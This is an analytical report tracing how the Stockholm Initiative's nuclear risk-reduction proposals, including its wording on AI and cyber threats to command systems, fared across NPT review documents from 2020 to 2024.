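| Time to decide | "Extending decision-times in crisis" | Not mentioned, though talks would cover lower readiness |
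| Nuclear and conventional systems | Address and reverse their entanglement | Discuss the effects of long-range systems that can serve both purposes |
| Who should talk | The five and the other nuclear-armed states | Mainly the five, taking account of other parties' views |
| Human control of nuclear use | Absent | Absent |

For AI, the most important change is the loss of the reference to command and control. A government could answer a general question about AI and nuclear risk by discussing logistics or maintenance, but it would find a question about AI in warning and command systems harder to avoid. The package cites the stepping stones as its basis, so the Berlin request still stood, but neither paper mentions AI and command systems in the same sentence.

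The group did not ask that a person make any decision to use nuclear weapons, or list the question among the topics for the five nuclear-weapon States. The introduction names unauthorised use as a danger, "including by non-State actors", which could cover a hacker or a terrorist group. But the proposal on accidents omits unauthorised use and deals only with miscalculation, misperception and accidental use.

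Another group of states had already written some of the missing language. In *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022), 17 governments, including Austria, ask nuclear-armed states to protect their command and control systems from cyber threats and to give up launch on warning. They took both measures from a UN working group's 2016 report, so the cyber request was several years older than the package. They also warn that automation has increased the potential for error and rapid escalation, but they do not mention AI. The package mentions AI but not command systems, and neither paper includes a demand for human control.

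The ministers did not prioritize technology in their public statements about the package. In July 2021 the foreign ministers of Germany, Spain and Sweden wrote in a newspaper article, available online as the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Stockholm Initiative* (2021), that technological advance "creates new risks and may even fuel a new arms race". But none of the steps they then listed for the nuclear-weapon states to consider concerned technology. In a press statement of 14 December 2021, the Stockholm Initiative's ministers described risk reduction as an area of "particular urgency" and encouraged all parties to draw on the package's language in any outcome document, but did not mention cyber threats or AI.

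### The proposed follow-up process

In paragraph 11, the group set out how the work should continue after the conference. Its firmest proposal was that the conference "should decide" to make "strategic and nuclear risk reduction" a standing item for the next review cycle. The phrase combines "strategic risk reduction", the term the nuclear-weapon states prefer, with the broader "nuclear risk reduction". Risk reduction would become a specific issue within Cluster 1, the Preparatory Committee's debate on disarmament, so delegations would have to address it at every session rather than only when they chose to raise it.

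Co-facilitators from both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states would run the work. They would collect relevant developments, lead discussions between the yearly sessions, and report to the Preparatory Committee and the next review conference. The arrangement would have given non-nuclear-weapon states a formal part in a discussion that the five nuclear-weapon states otherwise hold among themselves. It would also have made inaction easier to notice.

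All parties, and the nuclear-weapon states in particular, would describe their risk reduction measures in their national reports on carrying out the treaty. The next conference, then due in 2025, would draw on these reports to review progress and consider further steps. The group did not propose a common format for this part of the reports or any measure of success, so a state could report that it had held talks on AI without disclosing whether it used AI in its own warning system.

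Action 5 had similarly called on the nuclear-weapon states to report in 2014 and on the 2015 conference to take stock, but that conference ended without agreement. The new cycle would have improved on this by keeping the subject under discussion between conferences, though it would still have ended at a conference where a single objection could block agreement.

For work outside the NPT, the group suggested that the conference "could encourage consideration" of an appropriate UN body. This was the most cautiously worded proposal in the package, since the conference would neither create the body nor recommend creating it. The two suggested models were a group of governmental experts, which has a limited number of seats, and an open-ended working group, which admits every UN member. The second could have brought India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea into the discussion. Among the other proposals,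 only the high-level conference might have done the same.

The process drew objections before the conference opened. Liddle saw overlap between the package and what the P5 were already discussing, but told the VCDNP webinar that it was too early to plan a follow-up because the conference should first settle the scope and form of the discussion. Jáquez Huacuja considered the ideas for a UN body important but worried about dividing the parties into those "in" and those "out". An open-ended group would avoid the division that an expert group with limited seats would create. None of these ideas took effect, because the 2022 conference adopted no outcome document.

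### Does risk reduction make nuclear weapons acceptable?

The deeper dispute over the package is about how risk reduction affects disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) stated the objection in its January 2022 response to the P5 declaration on nuclear war. The six countries supported measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war as "interim solutions", but said that without a direct link to a world free of nuclear weapons, such measures "only contribute to the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely" (Irish government, *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Simon Coveney on Nuclear Disarmament Coalition*, 2022).

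The New Agenda Coalition's *Failure by the nuclear-weapon States to progress their nuclear disarmament obligations* (2024) concludes that claims to be able to manage nuclear risks permanently are "illusory". It argues that people are bad at judging probabilities in complex systems, and that AI, cyber capabilities and developments in space add to the complexity. It also cites the many false alarms that warning and command systems have produced, and research on accidents that suggests complex systems will suffer major failures sooner or later.

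An example with invented numbers shows the strength of this argument. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one use within 50 years would be about 40 per cent. Halving the yearly risk would cut that to about 22 per cent. This large benefit is a good reason to reduce the risk, but it would not make it safe to keep the weapons for ever. Nobody knows the real yearly figure. In another statement of 2024, the New Agenda Coalition asked how anyone could measure nuclear risks or decide what level counted as "safe".

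The coalition also worries that nuclear-weapon states may face less political pressure to give up their arsenals if they can present themselves as careful managers of them. For this reason, the 2024 paper rejects any distinction between "responsible" and "irresponsible" possession. At the webinar, Jáquez Huacuja turned this concern into three conditions for a useful discussion of risk reduction. All parties should understand that risk reduction does not replace disarmament or distract from it. It should not legitimise possession, for example by presenting nuclear weapons as useful for strategic stability. Finally, risk reduction measures should be interim steps towards eliminating nuclear weapons.

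The package already contained the group's reply. Paragraph 4 describes risk reduction as "part of nuclear disarmament" and adds that it can advance disarmament further. Paragraph 7(b) calls it an interim measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Wollenmann told the webinar that risk reduction was not a substitute for disarmament. The paper therefore explicitly meets Mexico's condition on interim steps and comes close to meeting its condition on replacement.

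The package does less well on legitimacy. The conference would have welcomed the five states' dialogue on strategic stability, the idea Jáquez Huacuja used as her example. The package also lacks a safeguard in the paper by Austria and others, who specify that supporting risk reduction "does not imply support for any possession or use of nuclear weapons". The Stockholm group would probably have found such a sentence hard to agree on, because several members rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence.

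The term "interim" also means little without a date. The group did not propose a deadline for eliminating nuclear weapons or tie any risk measure to a later disarmament step, such as requiring talks on reductions after an agreement on hotlines. The New Agenda Coalition wanted risk reduction linked to disarmament, but the package links them only by repeating old commitments alongside the new proposals.

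The reply works better for some measures than for others. Reducing the role of nuclear weapons in doctrine, or agreeing not to deploy a category of them, makes a state less reliant on its arsenal and is recognisably a move towards disarmament. Protecting a warning network from hackers instead makes the arsenal safer to keep, as would most of what the five might agree about AI. The technology passages are therefore the part of the package most open to the objection, unless the talks they call for lead to limits on the weapons themselves.

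Wollenmann's further argument, which also covers these cases, was that risk reduction improves international security, and better security makes it easier to cut arsenals. Liddle agreed that risk reduction could create the conditions for cuts. But the argument gives a nuclear-weapon state a reason to wait until conditions improve, and the coalition does not accept that conditions must improve before states cut their arsenals. Its members point out that governments have made arms control agreements during crises, and that those agreements improved relations.

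Some observers thought the package struck the right balance. In 2023, Paul and Ingram considered it a significant contribution that successfully linked risk reduction to disarmament, though Ingram had helped devise the approach behind it. Jáquez Huacuja herself valued the paper for recalling earlier NPT commitments and introducing the topic of emerging technologies.

The lists of supporters suggest that the two positions are compatible. New Zealand belonged to both the Stockholm group and the New Agenda Coalition. Kazakhstan and Thailand supported both the package and the Austrian-led paper, which Austria first submitted alone, as Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2022 NPT Review Conference* records. These governments evidently thought they could ask for safer command systems without accepting that anyone should keep nuclear weapons. The wording of a working paper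 could not determine whether the nuclear-weapon states would treat the request as a step towards disarmament.

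## The nuclear-weapon states' replies and the 2022 review conference

The five nuclear-weapon states would have to carry out most of the Stockholm Initiative's proposals, so its members approached them directly. After the Berlin meeting in February 2020, Sweden announced on its embassies' website, Sweden Abroad, that the group would deliver the declaration in the capitals of NPT parties in the following weeks. It also invited the nuclear-weapon states to an exchange of views.

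The five had met in London that month under the P5 process, their regular talks on nuclear matters, but issued no joint statement. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese website, cites reports that China, Russia and the United States disagreed about the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and that the five agreed only in opposing the TPNW. Britain made the process less closed while coordinating it in 2019 and 2020. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in the European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020) that the five then reported more on their talks and engaged with some non-nuclear-weapon states.

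### What the five told the group

Much of the evidence about the nuclear-weapon states' replies comes from people close to the Stockholm Initiative. Ingram, who helped design its approach, wrote in December 2021 that some of these states, which he did not name, had "responded warmly" and indicated that they would engage on the agenda. Paul and Ingram later held three roundtables on the group's work between May 2022 and January 2023. At one, representatives of nuclear-weapon states credited the group with helping to restore an atmosphere of open cooperation after the quarrel over the TPNW. These governments are also unnamed, because the roundtables were held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report what was said but not who said it.

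The nuclear-weapon states were warm towards the group but did not welcome all its proposals. According to Paul and Ingram, the stepping stone on reducing the role of nuclear weapons in doctrine drew the "biggest push-back" from these states in consultations before the conference. Some of their allies also resisted change. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that allied governments were lobbying President Biden not to adopt a policy of no first use. The request for talks on technology evidently met less resistance, which is consistent with how little it required of anyone.

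Britain's position is the best documented of the five nuclear-weapon states. Its ambassador, Aidan Liddle, gave his views on the risk reduction package at the public webinar in May 2021. Britain, France and the United States replied jointly in July 2022 in a paper that names the Stockholm Initiative. Ingram and Paul attribute no reply to Russia or China, so the warm reception they report may not include either country.

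All five states also submitted papers on related subjects to the 2022 conference, and Reaching Critical Will lists these papers. Russia's was *Nuclear disarmament: an area of shared responsibility*, China's was *Nuclear disarmament*, and one of the American papers was *U.S. Leadership in Strategic Risk Reduction*. These papers were not necessarily replies to the Stockholm group, since every review conference discusses disarmament and many governments were writing about risk.

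The same caution applies to the P5's joint paper of December 2021 on strategic risk reduction. The five submitted it seven months after the Stockholm group circulated its package, but they had been discussing risk reduction among themselves before the package appeared. Their paper also deals with relations among nuclear powers, whereas the package gives every NPT party a say in risk reduction. The paper is still important because Russia and China accepted it along with the three Western states.

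### The statement of January 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used these words in 1985, but the five had never before adopted them jointly. The leaders also defended nuclear deterrence, affirming that nuclear weapons, while they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. Each government said it intended to strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use. This wording was broad enough to cover hacking and false alarms, but the leaders did not mention cyber threats, AI or command systems.

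The Stockholm group had asked for something very similar in its package of May 2021, which proposed that the review conference develop a commitment from the 1985 statement. The best evidence that the group influenced the five would be a run of distinctive words shared by both texts, together with dates that gave the later drafters a chance to read the earlier text. Testimony from a participant would also help, especially from one with no stake in the answer. All of this evidence is weaker if the drafters could have taken the same words from somewhere else.

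The five nuclear-weapon states could have taken the wording of their January statement from several places. Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the 1985 wording at their Geneva summit in June 2021, and Putin and Xi Jinping did so later that month. In September the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative asked the five for a similar joint statement. In October the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, published model language for them to adopt (NTI 2021). Paul and Ingram call the January statement a "tangible stepping stone to disarmament", but do not claim that the Stockholm group brought it about. The group was one of several asking for wording that three of the five leaders had already used, and its effect on the outcome cannot be separated from that of the other groups and the leaders' earlier statements.

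The statement lost much of its value within weeks, when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February and Putin threatened any state that interfered. Many governments took this as a breach of the January pledge, although Russian officials denied that they had meant to threaten nuclear use. Paul and Ingram write that by early 2023 many people regarded the pledge as a meaningless "bumper sticker".

### Three governments commit to human control

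*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, appeared as a conference working paper on 29 July 2022, three days before the review conference opened. The three governments noted "with interest" the proposals of the Stockholm Initiative, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative and the American-led talks on creating an environment for disarmament. This was a direct reply with little substance, since they did not single out any proposal and placed the remark under disarmament and arms control. Under risk reduction, where the package would have been relevant, they welcomed the contributions of "existing initiatives" without naming any. They also offered to work with others on elements of risk reduction that the conference could endorse.

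In the same paper, the three states made a commitment that the Stockholm group had not asked for. They said that, consistent with long-standing policy, they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. They did not mention AI, but the commitment only makes sense if machines might otherwise replace people in those actions.

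The verbs "informing" and "executing" make the commitment broader than a rule that a human must take the final decision. "Informing" covers detecting and assessing an attack, and "executing" covers sending the order. An automatic system that launched missiles when its sensors registered an attack would plainly break the commitment. Software that told a leader an attack was under way without any officer having examined the evidence would probably break it too.

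Other words in the commitment leave room for interpretation. Each government decides which actions are "critical". "Involvement" is weaker than "control", and the three states did not specify how much of either they meant for a given task. Satellites and radars already process signals automatically, so the three cannot have meant that people do all the work. An officer who approved an AI system's assessment after 30 seconds would arguably be involved. The three offered no means of checking compliance, and since they described the commitment as existing policy, they did not expect to change anything to meet it. The commitment still gave other governments a public standard to cite. The Stockholm group later welcomed it but did not include it in the revised package it submitted two weeks afterwards.

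Russia could not have signed this paper because, in the first paragraph, the three states condemn Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and its "reckless nuclear actions", and call on it to live up to the January statement.

The three states give no reason for China's absence and do not say whether they invited it to join. Signing would have required China to condemn Russia, which may be enough to explain its absence. The paper also conflicts with Chinese policy by calling for formal, verifiable arms control treaties and for other states to join the three in halting production of nuclear material for weapons. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American group, reports in LCNP (2022) that China kept to its long-standing refusal to join arms control under existing conditions. Neither Russia's absence nor China's shows that it opposed human control, because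 the paper combined that commitment with a condemnation of Russia and demands that China was known to reject. A separate statement on human control would have been a better test of the two countries' positions.

### How the technology passage shrank

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference* shows how quickly the drafts followed one another. The chairs of Main Committee I and its subsidiary body circulated their first drafts on 12 August, the same day the Stockholm group submitted its revised package. The drafters had little chance to use the revision in those first drafts, but the original package had been available for 15 months. The chairs revised both texts and merged them on 19 August. The conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, issued a full draft final document, NPT/CONF.2020/CRP.1, on 22 August and two revisions on 25 August. After the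 conference failed, his last text remained on record as a working paper.

Main Committee I's draft of 16 August, published by the NPT Review Conference (2022), does not mention AI, cyber threats or emerging technologies. This is unsurprising because the draft mostly reviewed the past, while the subsidiary body dealt with future steps. But some of its language on risk closely resembles that of the Stockholm group's package. One sentence, on the elimination of nuclear weapons as "the best way to eliminate nuclear risks", shares 20 consecutive words with the package. The draft also calls risk reduction an "interim measure pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", as the package does.

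The 2022 draft final document, as quoted by Williams, also included a strong sentence on technology. It would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" arising from "potentially disruptive" technologies and from cyber capacities, and to refrain from any actions involving these technologies that could increase nuclear risks. Williams was probably quoting an earlier version, because the sentence is missing from the disarmament commitments in the president's last text, the NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022). In that text, the nuclear-weapon states commit to intensify their dialogue on several subjects, the last of which is "the potential implications of emerging technologies".

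| Text | Wording on technology | What it required of the nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones, February 2020 | "minimise potential vulnerabilities emerging from disruptive technologies and cyber threats" | Hold a dialogue that includes such measures |
| Package, May 2021 and August 2022 | "steps to reduce the likelihood of new technologies" creating or worsening nuclear risks; names cyber and AI | Nothing binding; the conference would encourage joint work |
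| 2022 draft, as Williams quotes it | "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" from disruptive technologies and cyber capacities | Take steps, and refrain from actions that could increase risk |
| President's text, 26 August 2022 | "the potential implications of emerging technologies" | Intensify dialogue |

The sentence Williams quotes is much closer to the Berlin stepping stones than to the package. Like the stepping stones, it pairs minimising "vulnerabilities" with "disruptive" technologies and cyber, in the same order, and the stepping stones predate the conference by two and a half years. This is fairly good evidence that the drafters worked from the Berlin wording or from another text that had borrowed it.

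The drafters must have had other sources as well, because neither of the group's papers contains the most demanding part of the sentence, the promise to refrain from risky actions. Read broadly, that promise could have ruled out both a cyberattack on another state's warning network and the use of unreliable AI in one's own, though each government would have judged for itself what increased risk. Sweden's 2019 paper had proposed agreements to avoid undermining command systems, and Austria and 16 other governments wanted states to protect such systems from cyber threats. Either proposal could have prompted the promise, although the sentence doesn't follow the wording of either. Paul and Ingram do not mention the sentence when they assess the draft, so the case that the group influenced it rests on its similarity to the group's papers and on the dates.

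The president's last text is firmer than the package in one respect. In it the five "commit" to dialogue, including with non-nuclear-weapon states, whereas the package would only have encouraged them to work on technology. But the commitment would have required little beyond discussion. The word "implications" does not presume that there is a danger to reduce, since implications can be good or bad. The passage mentions neither AI nor cyber threats. The text refers to cybersecurity elsewhere, but in connection with protecting nuclear facilities and material against theft and sabotage, a long-standing concern of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

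There is no public record of who weakened the passage. *Diversity is Key to Disarmament*, an editorial of 18 August (Acheson, 2022), reported that the nuclear-armed states were refusing new commitments and sending most of their edits straight to the chair, where other delegations could not see them. Acheson is a critic of these states, but the account fits how review conferences usually work. The final week was no more open. According to SIPRI, a small group led by the Finnish diplomat Jarmo Viinanen held negotiations before the president produced his revisions.

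Other demands on the five nuclear-weapon states shrank at the same stage. The Lawyers Committee found that the draft of 22 August committed them to a dialogue on establishing "a multilateral nuclear arms control framework", and that the final draft did not. The sentence on technology may therefore have been dropped because of a general resistance to new obligations rather than a specific objection about AI or cyber operations. SIPRI judged that the draft of 25 August mainly endorsed the treaty's existing aims without adding significant commitments.

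### The rest of the group's proposals on risk

The president's text kept more of the group's other ideas. The nuclear-weapon states would have committed to try to put in place "crisis-proof communication lines", notification agreements and contacts between their armed forces. They would have kept their weapons at "the lowest possible alert levels", a subject the package had listed only for discussion. They would also have developed "policies and procedures to increase the time available for decision-making".

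The president's aim of more time is close to the Berlin phrase "extending decision-times in crisis", but the wording is closer to that of the three Western governments, which had written in July that they had "policies and procedures" to give leaders sufficient time. The three had also offered secure communication channels and repeated that they did not target other states, and the same part of the president's text covers both subjects. The text may combine a Stockholm aim with language that some nuclear-weapon states had already accepted.

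However, they did not take up the three governments' commitment to human control. The list of risk reduction commitments also omits entanglement, which the ministers in Berlin had wanted the nuclear-weapon states to reverse. The dialogue on emerging technologies would have included the nuclear-weapon states and the other NPT parties, but not India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea.

The group got what it wanted on past commitments. The president's text reaffirms those of 1995, 2000 and 2010, and representatives of nuclear-weapon states told Paul and Ingram's roundtables that they considered such commitments important. Some governments had earlier dismissed them as products of their time. Paul and Ingram also count a passage on reducing the role of nuclear weapons as an important concession, because the five had resisted this item most. The concession may have been smaller than they suggest.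 Under the president's text, the nuclear-weapon states should diminish the "role and significance of nuclear weapons" in all their military doctrines and policies. This repeats almost exactly the wording of Action 5 of the 2010 plan, which the five had accepted 12 years earlier. The text adds the phrase "with a view to eliminating", but it uses "should" where other items use "commit".

The clearest borrowing from the package is item 39 of the president's text, which does not concern technology. In it, all NPT parties commit to take part in confidence-building measures that can "directly or indirectly, improve predictability in international relations". The sentence matches the Stockholm Initiative's wording for about 30 words. The item's other half, on dialogue to ease tensions, is also nearly identical, but the drafters removed the package's phrase "creating an environment", perhaps because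 it was too close to the name of the American initiative, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament.

Two matches this long in one item are hard to explain by chance, so unless both texts draw on an older one, the drafters took this passage from the package. They also strengthened the wording, as the group had wanted the conference only to "call on" states to do these things. The part of the package that the draft followed most closely therefore placed duties on every party, most of which have no nuclear weapons. María Antonieta Jáquez Huacuja of Mexico had warned against this in 2021.

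Main Committee I's draft stated that risk reduction "does not legitimize the continued existence of nuclear weapons". This resembled the safeguard in the paper by Austria and others, and went further than anything in the package. The president's text instead described risk reduction as "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for nuclear disarmament". This wording addresses critics' fear that governments would offer risk reduction in place of disarmament, and also rules out the excuse that risks must fall before arsenals can. But it does not address their other concern, that managing the risks makes possession more acceptable.

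The drafts also became less favourable to the January statement. Main Committee I's draft "welcomes" the statement and repeats its line that a nuclear war cannot be won. The president's text only "notes" the statement, omits that line and calls for concrete action to implement it. Acheson records that other delegations had asked for less praise of the nuclear-weapon states, which those states regretted.

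Nuclear threats caused a sharper dispute. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, the three Western nuclear powers and their NATO allies wanted to condemn "irresponsible" rhetoric meant to coerce, but not threats made for defence. Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and many others replied that all threats of nuclear use violated international law. The delegations settled on a commitment by the nuclear-weapon states to refrain from "any inflammatory rhetoric" about using nuclear weapons, which does not make clear whether a threat in calmer language would be acceptable.

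### What became of the standing agenda item

The Stockholm group had wanted the conference to make "strategic and nuclear risk reduction" a standing item throughout the next review cycle. Item 35 of the president's text contains a reduced version of this proposal. The chairs of the Preparatory Committee would "allocate time under cluster 1 for a structured discussion" on carrying out disarmament commitments in general, "including those related to risk reduction", and the next review conference would do the same in Main Committee I. So delegations could have spent the time on warhead numbers or testing and barely discussed risk.

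The co-facilitators and the discussions between sessions were dropped, as was the suggestion of a UN body. With no one responsible for the subject, progress would have depended on whichever delegations chose to raise it during the two weeks of sessions each year.

The proposals on reporting fared better. The nuclear-weapon states would have presented national reports twice in each cycle and developed a standard form covering their doctrines and risk reduction measures, which the package had not requested. In item 38 the conference also called on the five to report on their risk reduction commitments, including the dialogue on emerging technologies. A government that had avoided the subject would have had to explain itself or leave a visible gap in its report. It would not have had to disclose anything about its command systems, because the text allows for national security.

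Paul and Ingram concluded that the draft, if adopted, would have been a substantial success that the group could claim "at least in part". They had good access to the officials involved, and their judgement that the group helped to improve the mood of the talks is hard to test from documents. Their claim about the text is strongest for the passages on all parties and weaker for those on doctrine, where the 2010 plan is the obvious source. On technology, the group can probably take some credit for the sentence that Williams quotes. The words that replaced it, "implications of emerging technologies", also appear in the package, but they are so common in diplomatic writing that the match is weak evidence of the group's influence.

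### Russia refuses consensus

The conference met during the war in Ukraine, while Russian forces held the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant. Under the president's text, the conference would have expressed "grave concern" about military activities near the plant and "the loss of control by the competent Ukrainian authorities". It would also have supported the IAEA's efforts to gain access and stressed the "paramount importance" of ensuring that Ukraine's authorities controlled such sites. The passages did not name Russia, but accepting them would have meant agreeing that Russia should hand back control of the plant.

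Russia had signalled its opposition before the final day. On 22 August its delegate told the conference that "consensus is not something we see in this document" and that some matters were not negotiable, as the Arms Control Association's *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference* records. Paul and Ingram nevertheless write that other delegations had too little warning of Russia's final position. They blame this on Moscow's decision to send a junior team that could not negotiate on substance. They also write that political pressure to condemn Russia at every opportunity isolated its delegation and made negotiation harder. Some participants in their roundtables thought the Ukraine paragraphs had made a Russian veto certain. Others replied that Russia had damaged international law so badly that governments had to confront it.

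At the closing meeting on 26 August, Zlauvinen asked whether the conference wished to adopt the first part of the draft. According to the NPT Review Conference's official record, Russia's representative, Belousov, replied that Russia's one main objection was to five paragraphs he considered plainly political. He said Russia had asked throughout the conference for them to be changed, not deleted. He also denied that Russia was alone, claiming that many delegations opposed the text.

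Russia was the only state to oppose adoption openly, according to the Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*. But other states were also unhappy, as Belousov said. New Zealand, a member of the Stockholm group, expressed "deep disappointment" at how little the conference had achieved on disarmament, and Mexico criticised the draft on behalf of more than 60 signatories of the TPNW. Many of these governments might have accepted the text with reservations, as consensus allows, but Russia's objection meant they never had to decide. Belousov did not cite emerging technologies as a reason for Russia's objection, but the commitment to discuss them lapsed with the rest of the draft.

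## New wording and a smaller group, 2023 to 2024

The 2022 conference adopted nothing, so the Stockholm Initiative's proposals on AI and cyber threats entered the next review cycle with no more standing than before. The cycle opened with a Preparatory Committee session in Vienna from 31 July to 11 August 2023. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists no paper from the group, although Austria and ten other states submitted a new version of their paper on nuclear risks, and China submitted one on risk reduction. In a commentary included in the European Leadership Network's *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2026), the analyst Alice Saltini called on governments to use the Vienna session to start a moratorium on AI in nuclear decision-making.

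### Why the 2023 summary is off the record

Jarmo Viinanen of Finland, who had led the small negotiating group in the last week of the 2022 conference, chaired the Vienna session. On 10 August he circulated a draft factual summary. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists both the summary and a separate paper of recommendations for the next session. According to Acheson's *The Power of Procedure* (2023), Viinanen concluded that the parties would not adopt the summary and planned to submit it as a working paper in his own name, as chairs had done in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

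Iran objected even to that, with support from Russia and Syria. It complained mainly that the summary singled Iran out and gave a one-sided account of the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear programme. It also thought Viinanen had favoured Western delegations throughout. The committee still had to adopt a procedural report listing the session's documents, and Viinanen withdrew the summary so that the report could pass.

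Russia was more worried about the recommendations. Its delegate called them new and dangerous, arguing that earlier chairs had offered only reflections. Canada replied that the difference was slight. The paper remained under the title "Reflections", and the Stockholm group built on it the following year.

No state had previously stopped a chair from filing a summary as a working paper, according to VCDNP's *The 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee and the Working Group* (2023). Benno Laggner, a Swiss ambassador, called blocking the summary censorship. Governments therefore have no official summary for 2023 to cite when they want to show that somebody raised a subject.

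The nuclear-weapon states had their own objections to the draft. France resisted quoting in full the five states' promise to eliminate their arsenals. France and Britain denied that the January 2022 statement on nuclear war had implied any norm against using nuclear weapons, and the United States wanted more about the security environment. The disputes Acheson reports were about deterrence, disarmament and the TPNW, not AI or cyber threats. The five states issued no joint statement at the session, according to Hiroshima for Peace, and the British ambassador Corinne Kitsell told VCDNP's panel that the war in Ukraine was still severely complicating the P5 process.

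### The working paper of May 2024

The group published written proposals again on 28 May 2024, two months before the committee met in Geneva for its second session. In the Stockholm Initiative's *Stepping up efforts* (2024), 14 governments made recommendations under eight headings. They took most of the recommendations from the stepping stones of 2020 and updated some to reflect events. Instead of asking for New START to be extended, for example, they asked for a return to its full implementation and for talks on a successor. They also asked Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023, to renew it.

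Only one recommendation concerns technology as a source of nuclear risk. The group asked all states to "engage in a structured dialogue" on how AI and other emerging disruptive technologies, and the "cyber and outer space domains", affect nuclear risks and strategic stability. The dialogue would also cover "how to use new technologies to mitigate risks".

| Paper | Who should act | What they should do | Subject |
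|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones, 2020 | All nuclear-armed states | Hold a dialogue that includes measures to "minimise" vulnerabilities | Disruptive technologies and cyber threats, for example in command and control |
| Package, 2021 and 2022 | Mainly the five nuclear-weapon states | Work on "steps to reduce the likelihood" of new or greater risks | Delivery systems, cyber, AI and machine learning |
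| *Stepping up efforts*, 2024 | All states | Hold a dialogue on "impact" and on using technology to lower risk | AI and other disruptive technologies, cyber and outer space |

The recommendation is addressed to all states, so it includes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which the package had mostly left out, and gives states without nuclear weapons a place in the talks. But it makes no government responsible for starting the talks, and only a few governments control the relevant systems. The group seems to have chosen this wording deliberately, because the previous recommendation, on hotlines and risk reduction centres, is addressed only to the nuclear-weapon states.

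The verb is weaker than in the earlier papers. In 2020 and 2022, the talks were meant to produce measures or steps against a danger. In 2024, states would discuss an "impact", which is as neutral as "implications" in the president's 2022 text. The word "mitigate" describes what technology might do about nuclear risk, not what states should do about technology. As with the earlier papers, a government could cite this clause to support using AI in its own warning system.

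The new wording was broader but less specific. The group added outer space as a whole, where the package had mentioned only weapons against satellites. It did not restore the Berlin reference to command and control, and it left out longer decision times, lower alert levels, entanglement and unauthorised use. It proposed no forum or timetable for the dialogue and did not ask anyone to report on it.

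Despite these omissions, the group stood by its earlier requests, describing its papers of 2020 and 2022 as "central and valid contributions". But it did not ask Russia and China to match the commitment to human control that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made in 2022, which would have been an easy addition. Paul Dean, a US State Department official, had publicly urged both countries to make the same commitment earlier in May 2024. The group did not take up human control until its 2025 working paper.

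### What the chair recorded in 2024

The chair in Geneva, Akan Rakhmetullin, was from Kazakhstan, a member of the group. He issued the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) under his own authority. Its one sentence on AI reports that "some States parties" support further risk-reduction work by the nuclear-weapon states, including work to keep AI and "offensive cybercapabilities" from multiplying nuclear risks.

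This is closer to the package than to the group's new paper. The package had also asked the nuclear-weapon states for "further work" and named AI and offensive cyber capabilities. Rakhmetullin did not mention a dialogue among all states, the effects of outer space on nuclear risk, or the use of technology to lower that risk.

The chair left out the new technology wording, but not because he had overlooked the paper. His passage on a successor to New START matches it for about 30 consecutive words, and his description of risk reduction as a complement to disarmament rather than a substitute matches it for 15. Unless both texts drew on an older one, he worked from the group's paper or from statements based on it. He attributed the first passage to "some" parties and the second to "many". He may have left out the technology wording because few delegations had spoken about that item, or because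 he preferred wording that the group and others had used for longer.

Two other passages in the summary bear on new technology in nuclear forces, and Rakhmetullin attributed both to "some" parties. In one, these parties want debates on deterrence to give more attention to its risks, including "the unknown impact of new and disruptive technologies". In the other, mainly about nuclear testing, they ask the nuclear-weapon states to refrain from using new technologies to upgrade their nuclear weapon systems. Read literally, that request would rule out a good deal of AI in nuclear command. One party replied that some of the requests in the passage went beyond the test-ban treaty. The summary records support from "States parties" in general for computer security, but as part of protecting nuclear material and facilities. It does not mention human control of nuclear weapons.

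The labels "some" and "many" don't reliably show how much support a view had. According to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024), Rakhmetullin circulated a draft of the summary on the evening of 31 July, consulted the regional groups separately the next day, and sent out a revision early on 2 August. At the meeting that morning, Austria's delegate said that points about the TPNW attributed to "some States" had come from only one. China's delegate said he remembered many parties making an appeal on nuclear doctrine that the draft attributed to one. The final summary still attributes it to one. The "some" in the sentence on AI could therefore mean a single delegation or a few dozen.

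Egypt complained that these labels weakened the paragraphs on disarmament, while the paragraphs on non-proliferation kept the plain "States parties". It blamed pressure from the nuclear-weapon states, which it said had obtained their changes before the open meeting and then "looked on comfortably" as others protested. Brazil said some paragraphs repeated the views of individual nuclear-weapon states word for word. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and New Zealand wanted the chair to go back to his first draft. Instead, he published a version that kept passages they had criticised, including the view that the TPNW was not an "effective measure" towards disarmament.

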